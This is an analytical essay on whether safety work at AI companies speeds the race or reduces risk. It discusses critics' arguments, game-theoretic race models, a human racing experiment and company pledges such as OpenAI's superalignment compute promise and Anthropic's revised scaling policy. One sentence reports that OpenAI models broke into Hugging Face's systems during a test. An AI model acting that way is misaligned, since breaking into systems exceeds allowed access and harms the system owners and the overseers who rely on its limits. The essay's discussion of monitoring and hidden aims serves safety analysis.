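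80,000 Hours would prefer slower progress on capabilities, other things being equal, but it offers several reasons not to worry too much about every side effect. Nobody can draw a clear line between capabilities and safety research, and the field has a poor record of predicting which work will help with safety. Much of the work that makes a model more useful probably doesn't make it more dangerous. Rapid progress by the current leaders might keep less careful companies out. Delay could also be risky if computing power kept growing in the meantime, because developers could suddenly build much more powerful systems when they resumed.

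Remmelt has strong answers to the last two points. He asks whether OpenAI's haste with ChatGPT stopped Google from starting new AI projects, and it clearly didn't. He also doubts that the supply of computing power grows independently of the AI companies, since they were buying chips faster than Nvidia, the leading maker, could supply them. Their demand is a large part of the reason to make more. The point about the unclear line is harder to dismiss, but a researcher who can't tell which work improves safety also can't be confident that her own does.

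Doubts about whether a safety method works matter more when the method has harmful side effects, because a smaller expected benefit is less likely to outweigh the harm. Suppose that outside researchers and governments use the time before dangerous systems arrive to prepare, and that each month lowers the eventual chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. A safety method that brings those systems forward by two months then raises that chance by 0.1 points. The optimist, who expected the new method to lower the chance by 0.15 points, should still want it, while the pessimist, who expected a reduction of 0.006 points, should now consider it harmful.

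A classifier that blocks recipes for nerve gas hardly speeds up AI development, so even a small benefit justifies it. Research on making AI agents reliable enough to work unsupervised for a week is much harder to justify on safety grounds alone, because companies need that reliability to automate their own research. Interpretability research falls between these cases and is more difficult to judge. The fear that it will lead to large efficiency gains rests mostly on what future discoveries might allow, and it is at least as plausible that it will help detect hidden aims in AI systems.

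### False reassurance

The charge of **false reassurance** is that company safety work makes people feel safer than they are, so they stop demanding regulation. Remmelt says looking serious about safety helps companies "recruit idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians, and market to consumers". In a discussion of the essay, he compared them with tobacco, drug and oil companies, which have been good at keeping people from noticing the harm their products do. He believes nobody can make a general-purpose AI system safe, but society could still restrict what companies build. On that view, a safety team does almost nothing to make the systems safer and mainly makes restrictions less likely.

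If Remmelt is right that safety research is hopeless, the conclusion follows, because even a little reassurance does more harm than the research does good. But a commenter who accepted this logic found it hard to believe that the world would be better off if AI companies spent less on safety, and wanted much stronger arguments before accepting it. He thought that controls on AI systems might work long enough to get important safety research out of those systems. He also doubted that investors or regulators could tell an excellent safety team from a mediocre one. If they can't, a good researcher who stays away hardly reduces the reassurance, because the company hires somebody worse and makes the same public claims about safety.

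Some safety work makes people more worried, because a team that watches for dangerous capabilities may find them and outsiders may hear about it. Remmelt replies that warnings can also be marketing, because a model that needs a team to watch its capabilities sounds impressive to customers.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues against the most cynical version of this idea, that companies talk about extinction to promote their products, distract people from other harms or get their competitors banned. He points out that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without ties to large companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment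 at 10% or more.

This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere. But sincere people can still reassure others. Someone who hears a chief executive say that AI might kill everyone, and then hears that the company employs hundreds of safety researchers, could reasonably conclude that responsible people are handling the problem. The warning is much less reassuring if the company adds "and we don't know how to solve this, so please regulate us" than if it adds a list of its safety papers.

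Nobody has reliably measured how much company safety work weakens the demand for regulation. The companies' voluntary frameworks didn't stop California from passing SB 53, but they may have helped keep the law mild by making disclosure look like the natural thing to require.

The table of alternatives for Larch can be used to calculate how large the effect would have to be to cancel the safety team's benefit. The chance of catastrophe was 5.0% without the team and 4.6% with it, and would be 3.0% if every company slowed down. Suppose a law would slow every company down, making the risk 3.0% with or without Larch's team, and has a 40% chance of passing if the team doesn't exist. The overall risk without the team is then 0.6 × 5.0% + 0.4 × 3.0%, or 4.2%. With the team, the overall risk is that high only if the law's chance of passing falls to 25% (0.75 × 4.6% + 0.25 × 3.0%). One company's safety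 team would therefore have to reduce a major law's chance of passing by 15 percentage points to cancel its own benefit.

That seems like a lot for one team, but it is more realistic for the whole industry's safety publicity, including conferences, voluntary pledges and meetings with ministers. The comparison should then also include the whole industry's safety research, which may lower the risk by more than 0.4 points. If the research lowered the risk by only 0.04 points, the chance of the law would have to fall by only about 1.2 points to cancel that benefit. The danger of false reassurance is therefore greatest where the safety work is weakest, and a company that advertises a policy it doesn't intend to follow may well be making the world more dangerous.

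### Prestige and talent

People outside a company can improve its reputation. Remmelt's main example is the job board of 80,000 Hours, which advertised posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as "handpicked" to help readers with the world's most pressing problems. Some posts, such as prompt engineer, IT support and research engineer for products, had little to do with safety. Remmelt complained to 80,000 Hours privately and then publicly. It removed one advertisement, for a software engineer, because the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had at first. Remmelt suspected that more than half of the board's users knew little about the arguments against these companies. He wanted a link to advice on the downsides just above the button that leads to each job.

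80,000 Hours answered Remmelt in a comment signed "Benjamin". It disagreed that safety research at these companies is harmful, and said that working there can be the best career step for some of its readers, even in roles that have nothing to do with safety. It also said it lists only jobs that fit the considerations in its published guide, which warns people to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organization that might do great harm. The guide is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Remmelt's objection that people can apply without reading it, and a link to it would have been easy to add.

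Another commenter asked 80,000 Hours whether its advertisements gave the companies a halo effect, in which people think well of a company because an organization they admire recommends it. The commenter also asked whether any such harm was smaller than the benefit of getting people who care about safety into the companies. Nobody in the exchange had figures for the harm or the benefit.

Williams (2026) extends the complaint to the whole effective altruism movement in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that its members have become too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let machines inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The movement's prestige probably helped Anthropic most at the beginning, when much of the company's money and many of its staff came from effective altruists. Now that Anthropic is worth more than a trillion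 dollars, it has little need for a recommendation from a charity's job board. Any harm from a close relationship today is more likely to be to the movement's own judgment, if its members become reluctant to criticize companies that employ their friends.

AI companies compete fiercely for talent. Karnofsky counts it as an advantage that Anthropic's commitment to safety attracts talented people, but Remmelt could use the same fact against the company. If a reputation for safety attracts engineers who then make models more capable, the safety team has indirectly sped up the race. The size of this effect depends on where those engineers would otherwise have worked. An engineer who joins Anthropic instead of OpenAI probably changes the overall pace very little, but one who would have stayed in medicine or astronomy makes AI arrive sooner.

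### Whether to take a safety job

People who are worried about AI but take one of these jobs usually argue that somebody else would if they didn't. One of Remmelt's commenters argued that the company would otherwise hire someone less skilled and less worried about safety. It would still get its good publicity, he argued, and its staff would gradually care less about the danger, because people in an organization tend to adopt one another's beliefs. He thought worried people should even take capabilities jobs, because colleagues can dismiss a warning from the safety department as part of its job but may listen to an engineer who helped build the model.

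The replacement argument weakens both sides here, because if a company can easily fill a safety post, one person's decision to take it or turn it down changes little. If the next candidate would do 90% as much good, accepting the job adds only the remaining 10%. The candidate who loses the job will also go somewhere else. If she joins an independent safety organization, the person who took the job has indirectly given that organization a researcher. If she goes to work on capabilities at a rival, the company's safety team is only slightly better off, and the rival has another engineer helping it compete.

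The Effective Altruism Forum essay is skeptical of the "better me than somebody else" defense for engineers. The defense justifies building more capable models only if the engineer isn't especially good at the job, and the essay objects to having humanity's future depend on that. It also argues that people can do useful work outside the companies, since many policymakers are privately worried and most Americans support regulating AI. It recommends jobs in policy or at independent organizations such as METR, Apollo and Redwood.

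Remmelt objects to treating the choice to take these jobs as a private decision. One person who turns down a job barely affects a company. If 80,000 Hours and similar organizations stopped recommending the jobs and explained why, a whole community might refuse them, and the public would hear that people who understand AI don't approve of what the companies are doing. He would prefer to see less talented and "sketchy-looking" people join. A boycott could work where individual refusals can't, but it would leave the companies to people who don't mind the risk. Its supporters have to believe that losing talent and respectability would slow the companies down, or bring regulation, before the lack of cautious staff matters.

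Access to the best models is often the strongest reason to join an AI company, but applicants may get less access than they expect. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, a reviewer for the AI Safety Index, says that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on state-of-the-art models. But Transformer reports that access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. Applicants can ask what access they would have before accepting an offer.

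Employees can also warn the public, though the Effective Altruism Forum essay gives reasons to doubt that a new recruit would be much use for this. Companies will probably share the most alarming information only with senior staff. An employee who speaks out may lose access to sensitive projects even if she keeps her job, so she can usually raise the alarm only once. There may also never be one unmistakable sign of danger, so she could be tempted to wait for better evidence until it is too late.

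Remmelt thinks safety staff at these companies might be worth having if some of them exposed bad practices now. When he asked why nobody had, a commenter answered that present systems can't kill everyone and that everybody already knows what the companies are trying to build. The commenter expected people to speak up once somebody is risking the future of humanity. Remmelt thinks waiting until then leaves no margin for error. He also wants employees to reveal ordinary wrongdoing, such as illegally copied training data, because it could support lawsuits against the companies. He advises anyone considering this to meet a lawyer in person first.

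Open pressure from employees is less dramatic and may be easier to repeat. By August 2026, employees had organized a petition in favor of pacing, which means developing capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Altman called it "very important" and said OpenAI had helped word it, according to *AI #179 Part 2*. A petition doesn't slow development by itself, but a chief executive has more reason to respond to staff he would struggle to replace than to protesters outside.

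Some people now want every worried employee to resign at once and every careful company to stop building frontier models, whatever its rivals do, so that all the effort can go into politics. Scott Alexander calls this position "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" and opposes it. Decker (2026) also opposes it in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post that the company Mechanize sponsored to advertise for software engineers. Decker thinks careful companies can reduce the risk by monitoring their systems more closely during training and by delaying when something looks dangerous. Both are expensive, and he argues that only a company with a lead over its competitors can afford them. He expects that if the leaders stopped now, the companies behind them would catch up and take greater risks.

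## Why competing companies give safety less than they would jointly choose

Decker's claim that only a company with a lead is in a position to delay fits the economic theory of races. Economists have also identified two reasons why companies that would all prefer a slower, safer race may run a fast and dangerous one anyway.

A company that risks a catastrophe bears only part of the loss, which is the externality described earlier. Most of the rest falls on the public, but some falls on rival companies, whose business would end in the same catastrophe. The company also has a reason to release a better model before its rivals do, because it would win customers from them. The industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch from one company to another.

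Suppose the imaginary AI company Larch and its rival Alder are each worth $200 billion. If Larch delays a model by six months, the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy both companies falls by one percentage point, which is worth $2 billion to each company's shareholders. The delay costs Larch $3 billion in profit, $2.5 billion of which goes to Alder as customers switch. Together, the two companies would lose $0.5 billion in profit for a safety benefit worth $4 billion. Larch alone would lose $3 billion for a benefit worth $2 billion, so it doesn't delay.

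In this example, both forces are needed to prevent the delay. If the customers stayed, Larch would lose only $0.5 billion and would wait. If the customers left but Larch cared about Alder's survival as much as its own, it would compare $4 billion with $3 billion and also wait. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds impatience as a third force and estimates the size of each.

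None of these figures includes the public. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, or about $34 trillion for the US population. In most of Jones's scenarios, this kind of reasoning supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even giving no weight to future generations. So companies acting jointly for their shareholders would be more careful than they are separately, but probably still much less careful than the public should want.

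### When only the winner's care matters

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, whatever precautions the losers took.

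A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team winning safely at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and both have an enmity of 0.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. The rival would then have almost a 30% chance of the full prize, worth nearly 0.3, whereas losing would be worth only 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. So the leader has to lower its safety level until overtaking it is no longer worthwhile. That happens at 0.25, where the rival would have to cut its safety to 0.05 and would gain nothing, since losing is also worth 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. The leader wins and has a 75% chance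 of causing a disaster.

In general, the rival is indifferent when s − Δ = (1 − e)s, where Δ is the lead. The leader's safety is therefore Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0% |

Both teams in the top row would gain from an agreement to be completely safe. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.25, and its rival 0.2 instead of 0.05. But if the leader chose complete safety without an agreement, its rival would overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.8.

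In this model, Decker is right that a lead increases safety. But reducing enmity works equally well and doesn't require anyone to build more capable AI first. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects to reduce enmity, and steering research toward approaches in which skipping precautions saves little time. Safety research can help even if it never makes the most careful system any safer, because rivals gain less by skipping a precaution that takes less time.

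Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when chance determines each team's capability. The figures below follow from their formulas when the gap between the best and worst possible teams is worth as much speed as the gap between full safety and none:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
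| 2 | 1.0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about their positions in the race. Teams that know they are nearly tied have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. A team that knows nothing about its position would usually gain little by cutting corners, and doing so would put it in more danger if it won.

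The table also suggests that more competitors mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a model in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more companies, more of them go to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even when they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026) that companies stay in for the chance of winning, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them even if they had dropped out.

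But in an earlier model by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the race less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Economic theory therefore doesn't settle whether founding another careful AI company increases the danger, but it gives more support to the claim that a race between two companies is more dangerous than a monopoly.

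### When companies can slow down and respond

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, but real companies can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again, which gives them a chance to cooperate. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold represents how much capability current alignment research and public institutions can safely handle. It rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1.

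There is no risk while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits forever. The hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) can rise with the distance above the threshold. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β.

Pacing here means advancing at speed g, exactly along the threshold. To compare pacing with racing, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard, λ_eff. This is the constant hazard that would make racing forever, starting from the threshold, worth as much to a company as it is under the actual, changing hazard. The companies can settle into pacing together if

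λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is what the companies gain by racing. Racing instead of pacing raises both companies' speed by 1 − g, so each company's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this gain, both companies prefer to race.

There is also an upper cutoff, (1 − g)α. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up α rather than α − β for each unit of speed, because the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. So between the two cutoffs, racing is still the best response to a rival that always races. Above the upper cutoff, a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against such a rival, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

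Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the model with α = 2 and β = 1. If one unit of time is a decade, racing raises a company's profits by about 20% a year and its rival's racing lowers them by about 10%. The cutoffs are then:

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Only racing is stable | Racing and pacing are both stable | Only pacing is stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Hazard below 5% a year | 5% to 10% | Above 10% |
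| 0.9 | Hazard below 1% a year | 1% to 2% | Above 2% |

With g at 0.5 and a constant hazard of 4% a year, the companies race, although the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. Both are better off racing than pacing, so they wouldn't use permission to coordinate if they had it. Only something that made them count other people's losses, such as liability or regulation, could lead them to pace.

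Between the cutoffs, the companies do have a coordination problem. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 9% a year and a company on the safety threshold has a small lead. If it races at once, its future is worth 3.45 times its current annual profit. If it paces until its rival catches up, the multiple is 3.40 if the rival then keeps racing and 3.70 if the rival starts pacing too. The leader should therefore pace if it thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to do the same, so a company with a small lead doesn't need much trust in its rival to try.

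In January 2026, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favor a pause if all their competitors paused too, as one would expect between the cutoffs. However, this part of the model is of little use for a company already far above the threshold. While such a company waits for safety research to catch up, its existing models stay dangerous and it loses profit. If the leader is far enough above the threshold, it races forever, even at hazard levels where it would have paced from a better starting point.

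### What faster safety progress changes

Raising g makes pacing easier to sustain because companies can grow faster without risk, so they gain less by racing. In the table above, they can pace at a hazard as low as 1% a year when g is 0.9, compared with 5% when g is 0.5. An estimate of safety research's benefits based only on its technical results would leave this one out.

However, faster safety progress doesn't by itself rule out racing. Racing companies move away from the threshold at speed 1 − g, which is 0.5 when g is 0.5 but only 0.1 when g is 0.9. If the hazard rises steadily with distance past the threshold, it grows a fifth as fast in the second case. The extra profit and extra danger from racing shrink together, and Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain stable however close g comes to 1. This result depends on the danger growing with distance. If the full hazard appeared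 as soon as a company crossed the threshold, fast enough safety progress would make permanent racing unstable.

Even if the companies keep racing, faster safety progress keeps them closer to the threshold and lowers the risk. But research that makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold can also lead companies to race when they otherwise wouldn't. Suppose g is 0.5 and a new method of containing AI systems cuts the hazard above the threshold from 6% a year to 4%. If the companies were already racing, their risk falls by a third. If they were pacing, they now prefer to race, and their risk rises from zero to 4% a year.

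Companies don't know the hazard this precisely, so few would change their plans because of a single safety method. The example still gives a reason to prefer safety work that raises the level of capability people can handle over work that makes people more likely to survive recklessness. Fudenberg and Koh's model can't show how much work of either kind companies will fund, because its safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever companies do.

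### Hidden models and mistrust

Companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell. In an extension of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival sees a new capability only after a fixed delay, when the company deploys it. A company that breaks a pacing arrangement can race unnoticed during the delay and keep the lead it gains.

The longest delay at which pacing still works depends on how dangerous racing is. These figures come from their formula, with g at 0.5, a discount rate of 30% a year and a hazard that is the same at every distance above the threshold:

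| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing still works |
| --- | --- |
| 5.5% a year | 5 months |
| 6.0% a year | 10 months |
| 7.5% a year | 32 months |

Pacing fails below 5% a year however short the delay, and can work at 10% or more however long the delay. In between, secrecy can make pacing fail even when both companies want it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. Anthropic has said it plans to bring in evaluators of this kind.

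The problem is probably worse in practice, because an undeployed system can add to both its developer's lead and the risk before any rival sees it. In this version of the model, such a system neither earns money nor poses a danger. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during a test, and companies use internal models to speed up their own research.

Fudenberg and Koh want companies to see more of each other's progress, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Their conclusions differ because only Fudenberg and Koh's model lets companies respond to each other. In Armstrong's model, teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to skip safety precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can speed up if its rival does, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from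 speeding up in the first place. Openness about capabilities is therefore most useful when companies can respond quickly and have some arrangement to protect.

Faster detection of a rival's decision to stop can backfire. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that can never restart once they stop, each suspecting that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If they trust each other too little, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end. Faster detection can then make things worse at first, because each company is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop. It helps again once it is fast enough for each company to stop almost as soon as the other does.

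### People playing the race

Models like these show what calculating companies would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited volunteers online and paired them to play the heads of rival technology companies. The main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

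In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff, earning 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

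A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group. Someone in the 60% group who chose unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% chance.

Players in the two riskier groups had a lot to gain if both chose safe development. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safe development would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose unsafe development would each earn an average of 61 units in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Yet players in both riskier groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time.

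| Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum risk of 60% or 90% | 56% unsafe choices in both groups |
| Maximum risk of 10% | 64% unsafe choices, a small to moderate difference from the other groups (Cohen's d of 0.32 to 0.34) |
| Player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand | No clear effect |
| Rival chose unsafe development in the last round | Odds of an unsafe choice 1.8 to 2.4 times as high |
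| One step further behind, after both players chose safe development | Odds about 1.3 times as high, on the edge of statistical significance |

Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to 67%, so the rival's last move mattered a good deal. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered hypotheses in advance about the level of risk and the players' taste for gambling, but the data supported neither. They found the effects of rivals' choices and race position by exploring the data afterwards.

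The effect in the paper's title, falling behind, is the weakest of those emphasized in the paper. It was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. It also appears to reverse after a player has just made an unsafe choice, when being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. The evidence for an effect of the rival's last move is stronger but not conclusive. That effect could arise partly because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allowed for this, the increase in the odds shrank to a factor of about 1.3 and narrowly missed significance.

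The comparison between risk levels is also flawed. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the three groups at different times, and 69% of the players in the 10% risk group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% risk group. When they adjusted for nationality in their main analysis, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant.

The experiment is decent evidence that people match a rival's recklessness even when both would earn more by being careful, but it is much weaker evidence about AI companies. The players were strangers competing for a few pounds, with no lawyers, employees or regulators, and no way to talk to each other. Every player had a rival, so the experiment did not measure how much less reckless they would have been without one. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the game tested the incentive to finish first but left out harm to others.

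Language models have played the same game, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) found that some changed their choices when the same rules were presented differently. Human players may also be sensitive to wording, so a second experiment with different instructions would be more useful than another analysis of this one.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Fudenberg and Koh model companies that care only about profit, but note that pacing would be easier if companies also counted society's losses. With g at 0.5 and a hazard of 4% a year, purely selfish companies race. If their leaders cared about the harm to everyone else a quarter as much as about the loss of their own business, they would treat the hazard as if it were 5%, which is enough to make pacing possible. At a hazard of 1% a year, they would have to care about the harm to others four times as much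 as about their own loss for pacing to be possible.

Concern for others can also make a company race harder. If Larch's leaders think their own AI has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe and Alder's would have a 12% chance, the more they care about humanity, the more they want to beat Alder. Many founders of AI companies reasoned this way. If Alder's leaders believe the reverse, the two companies can race as hard as greedy companies would, even if everyone in them is conscientious.

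The size of a potential catastrophe may not even affect the decision to deploy a dangerous system. In Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, each player assumes that its rival will deploy such a system if it doesn't. Each therefore expects to face the catastrophe either way, and only the prize affects its choice. Tan concludes that even smaller disasters would not slow such a race, so they would not be useful as warnings. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that countries can have a selfish reason to pause if losing control of AI would be much worse than losing the race.

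The two papers disagree mainly about whether restraint by one side changes anything. The danger gives Larch no reason to wait if it expects Alder to build the system regardless, but a very good reason if Alder would stop when Larch did. So, at least for leaders who already believe the technology is dangerous, ways to verify a rival's restraint are more valuable than further proof of the danger.

In Armstrong's model, the winner also takes the whole of a fixed prize, but companies could agree to share it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to give away part of any enormous profits. In the earlier case, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety was 0.25. Suppose both teams pledge half the prize to causes they like, and money spent on those causes is worth 60% as much to them as money they keep. Their effective enmity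 falls to 0.5 and the leader's safety rises to 0.4. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.32, because the lower risk of disaster more than makes up for the money it gives away.

A pledge like this works only if rivals believe it, and a company that had just built the most powerful technology in history might be hard to hold to its word. Companies can also share the gains without a pledge. If several can sell similar models profitably, coming second isn't a disaster for any of them, and each has less reason to cut corners on safety. Fears of a winner-take-all race can therefore be partly self-fulfilling, since a company that expects to lose everything by coming second will take greater risks to win.

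The assumption that more safety always means less speed is the least realistic of the three. Some safety work makes products better, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of civilizational risk, points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all keep competition from reducing safety. In Armstrong's example, if teams could reach 0.5 on the safety scale without slowing down, none would go below it. The leader could then use its lead of 0.2 to take further precautions and reach 0.7, which would cut the chance of disaster from 75% to 30%.

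Competition would still push companies to cut precautions that only slow them down, such as long investigations of whether a model has hidden aims. More resources can help companies pay for such work. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources can lower the risk when there are few competitors and raises it when there are many, because the companies then spend too much of the extra money on speed.

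## What companies have done when safety was costly

Economists expect companies in a close race to drop precautions that only slow them down. The best evidence about whether real companies do this comes from cases where a company lost money, time or its place in the race by taking a precaution. Profitable safety work doesn't help answer the question, because a company would do it for profit alone.

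Four questions help in judging such an occasion:

- What did the company give up?
- Did its rivals do the same?
- Did the choice last?
- Would commercial interest alone explain it?

Commercial motives are often hard to rule out. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the leaders of Larch, the imaginary AI company, care about safety for its own sake, and a 50% chance that they care only about profit. After finding a dangerous flaw, they would be 90% likely to pause training if they care about safety and 30% likely if they care only about profit. If they do pause, the observer's confidence that they care about safety for its own sake should rise from 50% to 75%.

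But suppose the flaw has already caused a scandal, customers are nervous, and staff are threatening to leave. Even leaders who care only about profit might now pause 75% of the time, so the same pause should raise the observer's confidence only to about 55%. A company's precautions are therefore better evidence of its motives when it takes them before a public failure than after.

### OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team

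In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment*, the company's announcement, promised the effort 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that July, to be used over the four years.

To keep the promise, OpenAI would have had to give up chips it could have used to train or run its products. But the promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's computing power quadruples every year, a fifth of today's amount is 5% of the total after one year and about 1% after two.

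Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%.

Commercial interest can explain why the company made this promise and why it broke it. Promising a large research budget attracts talented people, and once they are hired, the company can use the chips for something else. Breaking the promise still hurt the company, since Leike went to work for Anthropic within weeks.

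### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards, and it would not train or deploy the model without them. In February 2026, the company replaced this policy with a new version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet.

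The old pledge did change what Anthropic's staff worked on. In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing staff to develop the classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons. The company activated these safeguards in May 2025 and still promises to maintain or improve them. It found their cost reasonable, but did not expect the same of the safeguards that more capable models would need.

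The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not arisen yet.

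Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Slower studies finish after more capable models are available. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone, since the research organization RAND judged that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

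Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
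| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a company to delay when it is in a close race with at least one careless competitor. That situation worries people most, and it is also likely. If Anthropic had five competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument for its safety, the chance that at least one could not would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

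Anthropic gave up nothing by making this change and gained the freedom to keep building. Its reasoning is respectable, because Fudenberg and Koh's model also implies that a company may be better off slowing down only if its rivals do. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well, and its old pledge was valuable because it applied even if they kept building, whereas no company has to pause if each waits for the others to be careful.

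Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for its most capable future models, so it could have hidden its retreat by keeping the pledge and defining them in a way that was easy to satisfy. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic itself. He adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

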